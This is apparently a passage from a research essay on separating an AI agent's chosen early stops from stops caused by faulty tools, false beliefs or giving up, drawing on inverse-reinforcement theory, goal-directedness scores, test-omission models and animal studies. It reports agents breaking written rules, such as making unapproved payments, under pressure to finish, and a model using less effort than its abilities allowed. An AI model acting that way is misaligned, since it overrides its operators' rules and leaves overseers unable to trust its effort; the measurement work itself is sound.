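Suppose an agent chooses to stop after two turns in half of its sessions and aims for ten turns in the other half, with a 10% chance of making an error on each turn. A two-turn session has an 81% chance of containing no errors (0.9²), while a ten-turn session has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). If we keep only the error-free sessions, about 70% of them are short, and their average length is 4.4 turns, although the agent aimed for an average of 6.

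The size of the bias depends on competence, whose effect the filter was supposed to remove. With a 1% error rate, 52% of the remaining sessions would be short, compared with 95% at a 30% error rate. Two agents with the same intentions could therefore look very different after filtering. If Wang and colleagues dropped the sessions marked as confused and still found that weaker models had shorter sessions, this would be only weak evidence that the models' preferences differ.

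A better method keeps the part of each session before the error and treats the session as censored at that point. In 1,000 sessions of this agent, 810 get through the second turn without an error, and 405 of those stop there, which gives the correct share of one half. But this again assumes that errors are equally likely in both kinds of session, which will be false if the agent takes on harder work when it plans to stay longer.

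### Many preferences fit the same behaviour

Even watching an agent in every possible situation, including ones where all its tools worked, would not be enough to separate unwillingness from inability without further assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about humans, but their mathematics applies to any agent.

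Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the agent's skills, errors and biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the observed policy.

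If an agent answers four letters and stops, several explanations fit its behaviour, however many sessions we observe. It might value answering letters but lose track of them, or it might dislike letters and be fully competent. Stranger explanations fit too. The agent could be indifferent to everything and happen to act this way. It could value exactly the actions it takes, so that stopping after four letters is a complete success. Or it could value the opposite of everything it does and be perfectly bad at getting what it values.

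Scientists often choose the simplest of several competing explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The strange explanations are simple by this measure, because a short program can construct each of them from the policy. A sensible explanation has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, people will pay more for something after seeing an irrelevant high number, and an account of human preferences would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

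The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is the weakest part of the argument, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. If an agent really works by pursuing certain goals with certain flaws, a description of those goals and flaws might be the shortest program that produces its behaviour. The argument may also apply too broadly. Someone could "explain" all physical events with a law that merely lists them, yet physicists still find simplicity useful.

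A harder point to rebut is that reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to prefer "it likes letters and is fairly good at answering them" to "it hates letters and is fairly bad at avoiding them".

Despite the theorem, an observer who knew an agent's whole policy could tell whether an early exit was chosen. A chosen stop, as defined here, is one that the agent would still make with working tools and correct beliefs, and the policy includes what the agent does in those conditions. The definition supplies what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a standard for interpreting behaviour that the behaviour can't supply. However, an ordinary log doesn't show the whole policy, only what happened in the harness the researcher used.

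The theorem still matters for questions that the dispositional definition of preference leaves open. The engineering agents that tended to stop right after handing in work may have had working tools and no relevant false beliefs. If so, their habit counts as a preference under that definition, but no amount of observation could show whether it reflects what they value or a flaw in how they pursue something else.

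### Adding assumptions

People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a reasonable way of getting it. Several researchers have tried to give computers such assumptions.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. Nobody would conclude that the student wanted to miss it. To help a program rule out that conclusion too, Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because the behaviour still fits an explanation that reverses both what the person wants and how they plan. They therefore add either the assumption that the person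 plans close to optimally or a set of tasks for which the program already knows what the person wants.

Tests of both versions on simulated agents in a simple navigation game gave mixed results. Learning how an agent plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. However, the program had to represent the planning with a neural network, and the resulting loss of accuracy far outweighed the benefit. Tasks with known goals are still promising for language models, because an evaluator can assign a goal and see how the agent fails at it. This would help only if the agent made the same kinds of mistakes in its free time.

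A wrong assumption about how an agent errs can lead to wrong conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how far an agent may depart from several standard models of behaviour before the inferred reward function becomes unreliable. But according to *Human irrationality* (2021), short-sighted planning can make a person's behaviour reveal more about their goals, provided the observer knows about the short-sightedness. Sonnet 4's paid visits to its preferred room in the four-room experiment were similarly informative to anyone who knew it had misunderstood the fee.

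Another option is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She may want his money, or she may want to lose so that he likes her. If she calls instead of folding, we can't tell which she wants, because we don't know whether she expects to win or lose. If we could read the program that controls her, we might see that it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, which would suggest she wants the money. This works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest. In practice, we could also correct her beliefs by showing her Bob's cards, then run the game again and watch what she does.

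### When mistakes look like caution

Economists have found the same confound in studies of people. Several experiments had found that people with lower cognitive ability were more averse to risk. Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, suspected that these people were just choosing more randomly, and designed an experiment to test this.

Participants went down a list of ten choices between a safe lottery and a risky one. Every lottery had two equally likely prizes. In the first list, the safe lottery always paid 30 or 50 Danish crowns. The risky one paid 5 or 60 crowns in the first row, and its higher prize rose to 220 by the last row. The more safe choices someone made, the more risk-averse they seemed.

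Suppose Ann and Beth are both indifferent to risk and care only about the average prize. Ann never makes mistakes. She picks the safe lottery in the first two rows and the risky one in the other eight. Beth has the same preferences but picks at random in a fraction e of the rows. Half of her random picks are safe, so on average she makes e fewer safe choices than Ann in the first two rows and 4e more in the other eight, for a total of 2 + 3e. If she picks at random a fifth of the time, she makes 2.6 safe choices on average and seems more cautious than Ann.

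The second list had different prizes, so that people switched to the risky lottery further down. Someone mildly averse to risk might make seven safe choices. With the same rate of random picks, that person would average 6.6 safe choices, so mistakes would now make them look less risk-averse. If ability affected only the number of mistakes, its apparent relation to risk aversion should therefore reverse between the lists.

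Andersson and colleagues invited a random sample of Danish adults by post to take part in an online experiment, and measured their ability with 20 picture puzzles. In the first list, with 1,756 people in the analysis, higher ability was associated with fewer safe choices (r = −0.073). In the second, with 1,142 people, it was associated with more (r = 0.114). The reversal also appeared among the 905 people whose choices could be analysed in both lists, so it wasn't caused by comparing different groups of people.

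They then combined the lists in a statistical model. When the model allowed only risk aversion to vary with ability, more able people seemed slightly less averse to risk, though the evidence for this was weak. When randomness could vary too, the estimated link halved and was no longer statistically significant, while higher ability was clearly associated with less randomness. The correlations were all small, and ability explained only about 1% of the variation in safe choices. But Mechera-Ostrovsky, Heinke and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences*, also found no credible link between ability and risk aversion across 30 studies.

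A free-time session resembles a single price list in that errors can look like preferences. Weaker agents will look less willing to continue if errors tend to end sessions, and more willing if errors tend to prolong them. Llama 3.1 8B may show both effects, since its free-time sessions were short and its sessions in the public-service study were long.

Andersson and colleagues could also treat mistakes as random and estimate how common they were, since each person made ten or twenty choices. But an agent's mistakes are often systematic (it may leave out a closing bracket on every attempt, for example), and a session usually contains only one decision to stop, so session lengths alone provide much less information about the agent's errors.

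## How can competence be measured and taken into account?

An evaluator who can't read an agent's abilities off its session lengths can test them separately and then compare what the agent does with what it could have done. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, turned this comparison into a score. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

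goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

Here "actual" is the agent's average performance on a task, "random" is the performance of a program that picks its actions at random, and "achievable" is how well the agent would perform if it made full use of its abilities. An agent that does everything it can scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated the agent's abilities.

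Suppose an agent has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks, which are 9.5, 8.5, 5 and 5 centimetres high. Random pairs average 14 centimetres, and the best pair reaches 18. Two agents, Ada and Ben, both build towers that average 16. Ada can measure accurately enough to find the best pair every time, so her achievable height is 18 and her score is (16 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.5. Ben makes such large measuring errors that he couldn't average more than 16 however hard he tried, so his score is (16 − 14) / (16 − 14) = 1, even though his towers are no taller than Ada's.

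### How simple tasks set the achievable level

Everitt and colleagues found the achievable level by testing each relevant ability in a separate task. In one task, the agent only had to estimate the height of a single block. It could measure the block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically about 10%. The researchers recorded how far off the agent's final estimates were.

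They then simulated an agent with the same errors building towers. In each round, they drew errors from the record and added them to the true heights, and the simulated agent chose the two blocks that looked tallest. If Ben's errors made the 8.5-centimetre block look like 6.5 and one of the short blocks look like 7, his simulated tower would be only 14.5 centimetres high. The average over 10,000 rounds gave the achievable level.

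| Task | What the agent had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers of nearly equal height | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
| Plan and Execute | Also build the two towers, despite disruptions | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
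| Combined | Do all of this without knowing the heights in advance | All five |

One disruption replaced the agent's action with a random one, and the other added a distracting passage from Wikipedia to the reply. Each had a 20% chance of occurring.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and newer models have since replaced all of them. Most performed below their own abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and the researchers couldn't rule out that these two were fully goal-directed.

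Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It added, "However, for now, I'll proceed", and built a poor pair of towers. The model stopped measuring early but did not end the session early. Still, this is hard to explain as a blocked or mistaken stop, because the measuring tool worked and the model had written that it should probably continue measuring.

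The larger task also produces a longer conversation, which can itself make a model perform worse. To test this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the small tasks one by one in a single conversation before asking them to build. The models generally did better this way than when they organized the same work themselves, so conversation length can't fully explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some conditions, and the researchers didn't test the other companies' models this way.

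### Rebuilding a fallen tower

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence more directly. An agent had to stack 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a preset height. The agent was then told that strong winds were the cause and that it could "either stop here or start over". In one published run, a preview version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks and stopped, writing that building might not be feasible. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15.

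A free-time experiment could borrow two features of this test. The option to exit appears at a known moment, next to the alternative, and the harness lists every valid action, so an agent has little opportunity to leave or stay by accident. But the published measure is the average height of the tower, which depends on skill and on when the tower fell as well as on persistence. The share of runs in which the agent started over would be a cleaner measure of persistence, though it would still depend on the agent's beliefs, because an agent that expects the wind to return has less reason to rebuild.

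Ranking the models by average height gave the same order as the main score, except for the Gemini models. Ranking them by the number of measurements in the single-block task gave a similar order, with one exception, but only when using the median. Weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same measurement, which raised their averages enough to hide much of the trend.

Encouragement had a limited effect on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Adding "Really go for it" to its instructions improved the towers it built, while adding a message that nothing matters made them worse, especially with five blocks. According to the paper, even the encouraged model remained well below the level its abilities allowed, although this is hard to reconcile with its nearly full score on the same task. Even when encouragement works, that alone can't show that a model had been unwilling, because the model may also infer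 from the message how much accuracy the user expects.

### When the score goes wrong

The formula assumes that agents make a full effort on the small tasks. An agent that always stops after one measurement will make large errors when measuring is the whole task, so the simulation will underestimate what it can achieve. If it then takes one measurement per block in the larger task, it can score 1 without ever making a full effort. Everitt and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this problem because it uses the single-block task to measure ability, but also uses the number of measurements in that task as an alternative measure of goal-directedness. They argue that small tasks need less motivation, and the drop in measurements fits this. But the drop shows only that models try harder on the small tasks, and they may still hold back on them.

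The agent must also understand how the small tasks fit together. The researchers read the logs and found that models nearly always had the right general approach. But in three of the four tasks, the researchers had to add a hint that the first arrangement an agent thinks of may not be the best. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o could build a given arrangement almost perfectly, yet did no better than other models when they also had to plan it. Their low scores could reflect a lack of effort or difficulty keeping a plan in mind while carrying it out, an ability that none of the small tasks tested.

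The score is also least precise for the weakest agents. If random towers average 14 centimetres and an agent could achieve only 14.4, an actual average of 14.2 gives a score of 0.5. An error of 0.2 centimetres in that average would move the score to 0 or 1. The researchers also excluded runs that went on too long, mostly from smaller models, and dropped a model from any task it had failed to understand. They left out reasoning models altogether because these often invented the environment's replies.

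A free-time session has no assigned goal, so there is no performance to put into the formula. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures break down when goals are coarse or underspecified, as summarised in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The formula can still show whether an agent uses its abilities on assigned work in the same harness. If the agent doesn't, a short free-time session is less surprising and is weaker evidence about free time in particular.

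Arghal and colleagues compared an agent's actions with its internal picture of its surroundings. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate grids, and trained a separate program to reconstruct from the model's internal activity where it placed itself, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9% of its wrong moves would have been right if the reconstructed grid had been the real one. Many failures may therefore have come from false beliefs rather than a lack of effort. However, the reconstruction labelled only about 70% of squares correctly, so it could sometimes make a wrong move look right by mistake. Editing the internal activity mostly failed to change the model's behaviour, so it is uncertain whether the model used this picture to choose its moves.

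### Scoring competence and consistency alongside a preference

The tests by Everitt and colleagues give the agent a goal, whereas a preference test measures what an agent does when several answers are acceptable. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) measured such choices in 16 models and reported two other scores with each result. The competency score measures whether the model can pursue a clear goal in the same setting, and the reliability score measures how consistent its choices are.

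In one test, an agent assigned tasks to four workers over 30 periods. Giving the biggest tasks to the most productive workers raised the company's revenue but made pay unequal, because workers were paid by task size. The prompt listed high revenue and equal pay as goals without ranking them. Equalizing pay cost about 30% of the highest possible revenue. The main result is a score that runs from 0 for an agent that equalizes pay to 1 for one that maximizes revenue.

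To measure competency, Fish and colleagues ran the same environment with only one goal at a time. When the goal was revenue, they divided the agent's revenue by the highest possible revenue. When it was equality, they divided the remaining pay gap by the largest possible gap and subtracted the quotient from 1. The competency score is the average of the revenue and equality results. The reliability score is 1 minus the standard deviation of the main score across 18 runs.

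| Model | Equality (0) to revenue (1) | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to favour revenue slightly more than GPT-5 does, but it could not reliably achieve either goal when it had only one. Assigning tasks carelessly can also produce a score between the two extremes, which looks like a compromise. Claude 4.1 Opus could reliably achieve either goal alone, but each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8, so its average of 0.19 combines two kinds of behaviour.

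Consistency and competence can't replace each other. An agent that omits the same bracket in every session would leave at the same point every time and get a perfect reliability score despite the error. Claude 4.1 Opus is an example of competence without consistency.

In their other main test, Fish and colleagues asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger sum later. They found the interest rate that best fitted each model's choices and based the reliability score on how closely it fitted. To measure competency, they told the model which interest rate the user wanted and counted how often it chose correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no competency score here because Google had retired it before the researchers collected the data. Competence and preference tests should therefore run at the same time, while the same version of the model is still available.

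An alternative is to make the tasks so easy that competence hardly matters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) criticizes tests that confuse a model's tendencies with its abilities, and uses simple questions with three options instead. Two options match opposite tendencies, and the third is irrelevant or clearly worse, so a model that answers at random can be detected by how often it picks the third.

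One of their examples is a choice between a red pot and a blue pot of money, where the goal is to get the most money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference does. Each question therefore has a range of tendencies, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, that lead to the right answer. For a model with tendency θ, the chance of success is proportional to

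σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and a determines how steep it is. The researchers scale the result so that the chance reaches 1 in the middle of the range. They then estimate θ by finding the value that best explains which questions the model got right.

Adding estimates of how much each question depended on such tendencies improved predictions of success on unfamiliar benchmarks only slightly, by an average of 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using easy questions didn't remove all ambiguity either. Llama 3.2 remained cautious about answering questions beyond its knowledge when the prompt told it to be bold, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was resisting the instruction or unable to follow it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), which extends the method, likewise predicts success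 from a single tendency only if abilities and other tendencies are irrelevant to the question.

### Checks for a free-time experiment

Wang and colleagues could have added a competence test to their free-time experiment by giving each model the same container, tools and ten-turn cap, but with an assigned task, such as finding a web page about octopuses, saving a short summary and reading the file back. An agent that regularly fails such a task probably can't do much with its free time either. The public-service study by Kozachek and Srivastava came close to doing this, since it included sessions with an explicit task in the same environment as the open-ended ones.

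To measure competence, the evaluator could collect the projects that all the models chose for themselves and assign a sample of them to every model. One easy task isn't enough, because agents may attempt harder things in their free time, and a model that can save a summary may still fail to program a fractal. A model that succeeds at the assigned projects probably has the skills to continue with them when it has a choice. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model can also fail through lack of effort.

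The agent must also understand how to end the session. In a separate session, an evaluator can ask what the "done" tool does, how many turns there are, and what happens after a plain-text reply. Since correct answers don't guarantee correct use, two short exercises should follow. In the first, the agent has to call "done" on the third turn, and in the second, it has to use all ten turns without calling it. A model that fails the first exercise may stay by accident, and one that fails the second may leave by accident. Llama 3.1 8B, which spent 50 turns rewriting a summary in the public-service study, might well fail the first.

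The evaluator can then require a minimum success rate for tool calls. If each call has an independent 95% chance of succeeding, only about 60% of ten-call sessions will have no failures (0.95¹⁰). For 90% of these sessions to have no failures, about 99% of calls must succeed. That is stricter than necessary if the agent usually recovers from errors, so it makes more sense to count the sessions in which an error stopped the agent from continuing what it was doing.

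The number of tests matters too. A model that succeeds in 18 of 20 assigned sessions has an observed success rate of 90%, but its true rate could easily be 75%. An evaluator would need to see 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is above 90%. Fish and colleagues offer one way to choose a cut-off. Simple rule-based programs scored above 0.9 on competency in their worker test, so a model that scores well below that can't do work that simple programs can.

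The evaluator should fix the cut-off before looking at the free-time sessions. Otherwise it is easy to try several and keep the one that gives the most interesting trend. The cut-off should also keep or exclude all of a model's sessions in a particular harness together, since dropping only the sessions with errors favours short ones. However, excluding models with poor tool skills would probably remove much of the lower end of Wang and colleagues' capability range, and a trend can weaken simply because the remaining models are more alike.

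### How test researchers treat skipped questions

People who design school tests face a similar problem when students leave questions unanswered. A blank may mean that the student didn't know the answer, or that the student knew too little to be sure and preferred not to guess. Students also differ in how readily they skip. Kreitchmann, Abad and Ponsoda (2018), in *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, estimate ability and the tendency to skip together. In their model,

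chance of skipping = chance of not knowing the answer × chance of skipping when one doesn't know

The chance of not knowing the answer depends on the student's ability and the question, while the chance of skipping it depends only on the student's tendency to skip.

Suppose Carla and Dan each skip four questions on a 40-question test. Carla doesn't know the answers to 20 questions, and she skips four of those and guesses the other 16. Dan doesn't know the answers to four and skips them all. Carla therefore skips 20% of the questions she can't answer, while Dan skips 100%. An evaluator can estimate this difference from their correct and incorrect answers, even without seeing which answers were guesses.

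The same division could apply to an agent that gives up after failure. Its chance of leaving for this reason is the chance of getting stuck multiplied by the chance of leaving once stuck. Two models might leave equally often, one because it rarely gets stuck but always gives up when it does, and the other because it often gets stuck but usually tries again. Tool results would provide evidence of ability, as right and wrong answers do in a test.

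Kreitchmann and colleagues found that the tendency to skip questions is harder to estimate for high-ability students. Dan met only four questions he couldn't answer, so there is little evidence about what he does when he gets stuck. Very capable agents would present the same problem, because sessions in which nothing goes wrong can't show how an agent responds to failure.

An agent's early exit is more like leaving the rest of a test unanswered than skipping a single question. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (Guo and Xu, 2019) models both. In this model, the chance that an answer is missing depends on the student's tendency to leave blanks, the question, the answer the student would have given, and the number of earlier blanks. Each blank makes the next one more likely, so a student who starts leaving blanks tends not to resume answering. The model also estimates how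 closely ability and the tendency to leave blanks are related, rather than assuming they are independent.

For an agent, the corresponding model would treat each turn as a question. The chance of a chosen stop would depend on the agent's general tendency to stop, the kind of work it was doing and the number of recent errors. A second part of the model would estimate the agent's tool skill from the success of its calls. The model should allow the effect of skill on stopping to differ between activities. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) found that ability strongly affected whether people answered a set of mostly mathematical questions, but had little effect on whether they answered questions on logic and verbal comprehension. Tool skill might similarly affect how long an agent stays with programming but not how long it stays with writing.

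The analogy has limits. Kreitchmann and colleagues assume that people who take a test want a high score, but a free-time session has no score. More importantly, these methods usually rely on hundreds or thousands of students, while Wang and colleagues tested 20 models. With that few models, if the measured correlation between skill and the tendency to stop were 0.5, the true value could plausibly be from about 0.1 to 0.8. More sessions would improve the estimate for each model, but there would still be only 20 models.

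### When adjustment removes a real effect

The main objection to adjusting for capability across models is that capability may change what models prefer. A more capable model might find more to do in an empty container and be less inclined to stop, even if all the models' tools worked equally well. Comparing only models of equal capability would then remove the effect the researcher was looking for.

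Suppose free-time sessions grow by two turns for every ten points on a capability index, one from greater interest in the work and the other from fewer tool failures. If a researcher adjusts for the index, the whole trend disappears and capability seems to have no effect on interest. If the researcher instead compares models with the same rate of tool failures in this harness, only the turn due to fewer failures disappears, which correctly leaves the one turn due to interest.

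Adjusting for a specific skill is therefore better than adjusting for a general measure such as the Intelligence Index, but it works only when capability and tool skill don't rise and fall together. If every capable model handles the tools well and every weak one badly, there are no comparable models. A statistical program may still produce an adjusted figure, but that figure will depend on assumptions about models that nobody tested. Tool skill could also affect preferences directly. If training on the command line makes a model both better at using it and more inclined to choose it, adjusting for the skill would remove part of a real preference.

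The formula used by Everitt and colleagues carries less of this risk because it compares each agent with its own achievable performance. If more capable models make fuller use of their abilities, they will still get higher scores. Among the eight models from 2025, goal-directedness was not strongly related to capability.

Whether to adjust for competence depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. A company that will keep its current harness can use the unadjusted session lengths. Adjustment is right for predicting how long a model would continue if an engineer repaired the tools, or for comparing one model's sessions on two tasks that need different tools. It is also right when two models differ in tool skill for an incidental reason, such as familiarity with one harness's format.

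Readers will have different questions, so it makes sense to report session length, tool success and the rate of chosen stops separately rather than combine them into one adjusted score. Pohl, Ulitzsch and von Davier proposed something similar for international school tests in 2021. Freie Universität Berlin explained that country rankings can change depending on how much weight researchers give to different aspects of how students approach the test.

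## Which changes to an experiment reveal whether a stop was chosen?

An experimenter can test an explanation for an early exit by removing the supposed cause and running the session again. If an agent stopped after answering four letters because its save command failed, it should answer more once the command works. The table shows how six such changes should affect each kind of exit.

| Change | Chosen stop | Blocked stop | Mistaken stop | Giving up after failure | Explanations that still predict the same |
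|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair or simplify the tools | Remains | Disappears | Remains, unless a faulty tool result caused the false belief | Mostly disappears | Chosen and mistaken; blocked and giving up |
| State plainly what remains to be done | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Remains | All except mistaken |
| Ask after the stop whether the agent wants to resume | Agent declines | Agent accepts, then fails at the same step | Agent declines if it thinks it has finished, accepts if it was waiting for an instruction | Agent usually declines | Chosen, giving up, and a belief that the work is finished |
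| Make stopping take an extra step | Slightly rarer | Unchanged | Nearly unchanged | Slightly rarer | Chosen and giving up; blocked and mistaken |
| Make continuing more attractive | Rarer | Unchanged | Unchanged if the agent thinks nothing is left | Rarer, because the agent tries for longer | Chosen and giving up; blocked and mistaken |
| Break the tools of a capable model | About as common as before | Appears | Appears if the faults mislead the agent | Appears after repeated errors | Blocked, mistaken and giving up |

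No single change separates all four explanations, but the first two together can show that the agent chose to stop. They show this if it still stops after four letters when its save command works and the prompt says that 36 letters are unanswered. The experimenter can separate a blocked agent from one that gave up by offering to let it resume.

### Repairs and plain information

A repair should change only the difficulty of the session. Replacing the command line with a simple tool for saving text would prevent many errors, but it would also give the agent less to do, because it could no longer draw a fractal. A safer repair keeps the tools and has the harness accept a call with a missing bracket, or return a correct example with each error message. An agent that has failed five times may expect to fail again, so the experimenter should make the repair in a fresh session or tell the agent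 about it.

Built-in settings often change several things at once. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by persistent agents, considered switching off the part of a harness that pushes agents to complete their tasks. The researchers left it on because the same switch would also have removed advice to check results and use full file paths, making the agents less competent as well as less persistent.

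Giving an agent information can have side effects too, as when a letter count in the four-room experiment became a target. A message telling the agent what work remains should therefore add that it is free to stop. In a free-time session no work remains, but the agent may still have false beliefs about how many turns it has or whether someone is about to reply. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max was supposed to carry out a whole research project. It stopped after four turns, having written only a hypothesis, and ended with "Ready for your next instruction." The study says that the agent gave up, but it is equally plausible from the message that the agent was waiting for a user. Telling it that no instruction was coming would have tested whether it was waiting.

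### Asking the agent to resume

An agent that resumes work when the harness prompts it may be treating the prompt as an instruction. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such prompts by giving 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that lacked an approval. In one condition, the session ended when the agent stopped. In the other, the prompt told the agent not to stop until it had finished, and the harness sent it back to work up to six times.

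With this pressure, the share of runs in which agents broke a rule written in an internal document rose from 32.2% to 43.6%, and the median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41. As a control, the harness sent back only a line saying that the message was automatic and not from the user. In 23 of 24 comparisons, this line didn't significantly change how often agents broke the rules, so the instruction to continue seems to have mattered more than the extra turn. These comparisons covered rule-breaking, though, and don't show how much ordinary work agents did after the line.

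One of the smaller models in the study, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tool at all, so some of its apparent rule-following was an inability to carry out the task.

Resuming isn't always evidence that the agent stopped too soon. In *Grading the Grader* (2026), a data-analysis agent produced a usable answer on 94 of 98 tasks after a reminder, but in most cases it had already worked out the answer and had only failed to present it as a single number. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested whether a model that lost accuracy after additional training had "only stopped too soon". The researchers removed the end of its replies, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to eight times. This recovered 41% of the extra loss after one kind of training and only 6.5% after another, so stopping early was at most part of the problem. The same cue made most of the undamaged models slightly worse,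 by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points.

The state of the work can also prompt an agent to continue. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) hid the task description from agents and found that they still acted more often when the screen suggested an obvious next step, such as buying a product whose size and colour they had already selected. An agent that returns to a half-finished file may likewise be responding to the file.

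Zheng and colleagues calculated that starting a new agent whenever one quit would have added 4.4 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 3.5 on FrontierSWE. The unused time was clearly useful, but a new agent's run doesn't show whether the agent that quit would have resumed.

The experimenter should compare the agent's response to a neutral offer to continue or stop with its response to a bare notice, and look at what the agent does if it chooses to continue, because a blocked agent will make the same malformed call again.

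### Changing the price of stopping or the value of continuing

Some harnesses already make stopping harder. In *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), the harness accepts a request to stop only if the agent has reached its target, or has completed at least six experiments and varied at least four different settings. A requirement this strict would hide a preference for stopping. In a free-time study, it is enough to require one extra sentence or confirmation to stop, and continuing should take the same effort on that turn. Otherwise, an agent that can't manage the extra step will continue without having chosen to.

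Changing what the agent gets by continuing is more informative, because a formatting error doesn't depend on how attractive the next activity is. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (Keeling, Street and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea from animal research, where experimenters test, for example, how much cold an animal will tolerate for better food. Nine models were asked to choose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. Choosing 3 also brought a "momentary feeling of pain", which the prompt rated from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ mostly chose 3 when the stated pain was low and switched to other options when it passed a certain level.

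The experiment had two checks on competence. Without pain or pleasure, all nine models chose 3 in 50 out of 50 runs, so they could play the game. And since 2 gives more points than 1 with no added penalty, a model that chose 1 had either misunderstood the game or was too cautious. Llama 3.1 8B passed the first check but hardly responded to the pain. Each extra point of pain multiplied its odds of choosing 3 by 0.90, compared with 0.06 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

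The prompt only described the pain, so a model could also respond by imitating what people would do. A free-time study can change something the agent encounters directly, such as the subject of the articles it can read.

### Breaking a capable model's tools

Researchers can test whether faults alone are enough to shorten sessions by giving a capable model the same faults that a weak model encountered. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an accidental version of this test. An agent was running chemistry calculations when several failed in a row because the machine had no working graphics processor. After the third failure, the agent wrote that the failures were a pattern and set itself a rule for stopping. After the fourth, it halted the campaign, exported its files and paused.

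A test could replay the errors from a weak model's sessions at the same turns in a capable model's sessions. If the capable model leaves equally early, the errors are enough to explain the weak model's short sessions, though the weak model might also prefer to stop. If the capable model stays, the weak model may have a stronger preference for stopping or may be worse at working around errors. Repairing the weak model's own tools would better distinguish these two explanations.

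*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) mentions a benchmark, FeasiGen, that removes a tool the task requires and counts how often agents carry on anyway. This measures whether an agent recognizes that it is blocked. The test would work less well when agents have free time, because an agent that loses one tool can choose an activity that doesn't need it.

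### The rat that won't press the lever

Neuroscientists have a similar problem when a drug makes a rat press a lever less often. The rat may have lost interest in the food or become unable to press, or pressing may now seem like too much effort. In 1991, John Salamone and colleagues introduced a test in which a hungry rat can press a lever for food pellets it likes or eat ordinary chow that is already in the cage. Untreated rats mostly press the lever. Rats given a low dose of haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, press less and eat more chow.

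Rats on the drug still eat the chow, which shows that they are hungry and able to eat. When both foods are freely available, they still prefer the pellets, so they haven't stopped liking them. Rats fed beforehand, by contrast, eat less chow as well as pressing less.

A related maze experiment tests ability more directly. Rats with depleted dopamine tend to avoid climbing a barrier for a large portion of food if they can get a small portion without climbing. When the easy route has no food, they climb the barrier, which shows that they were able to climb it all along.

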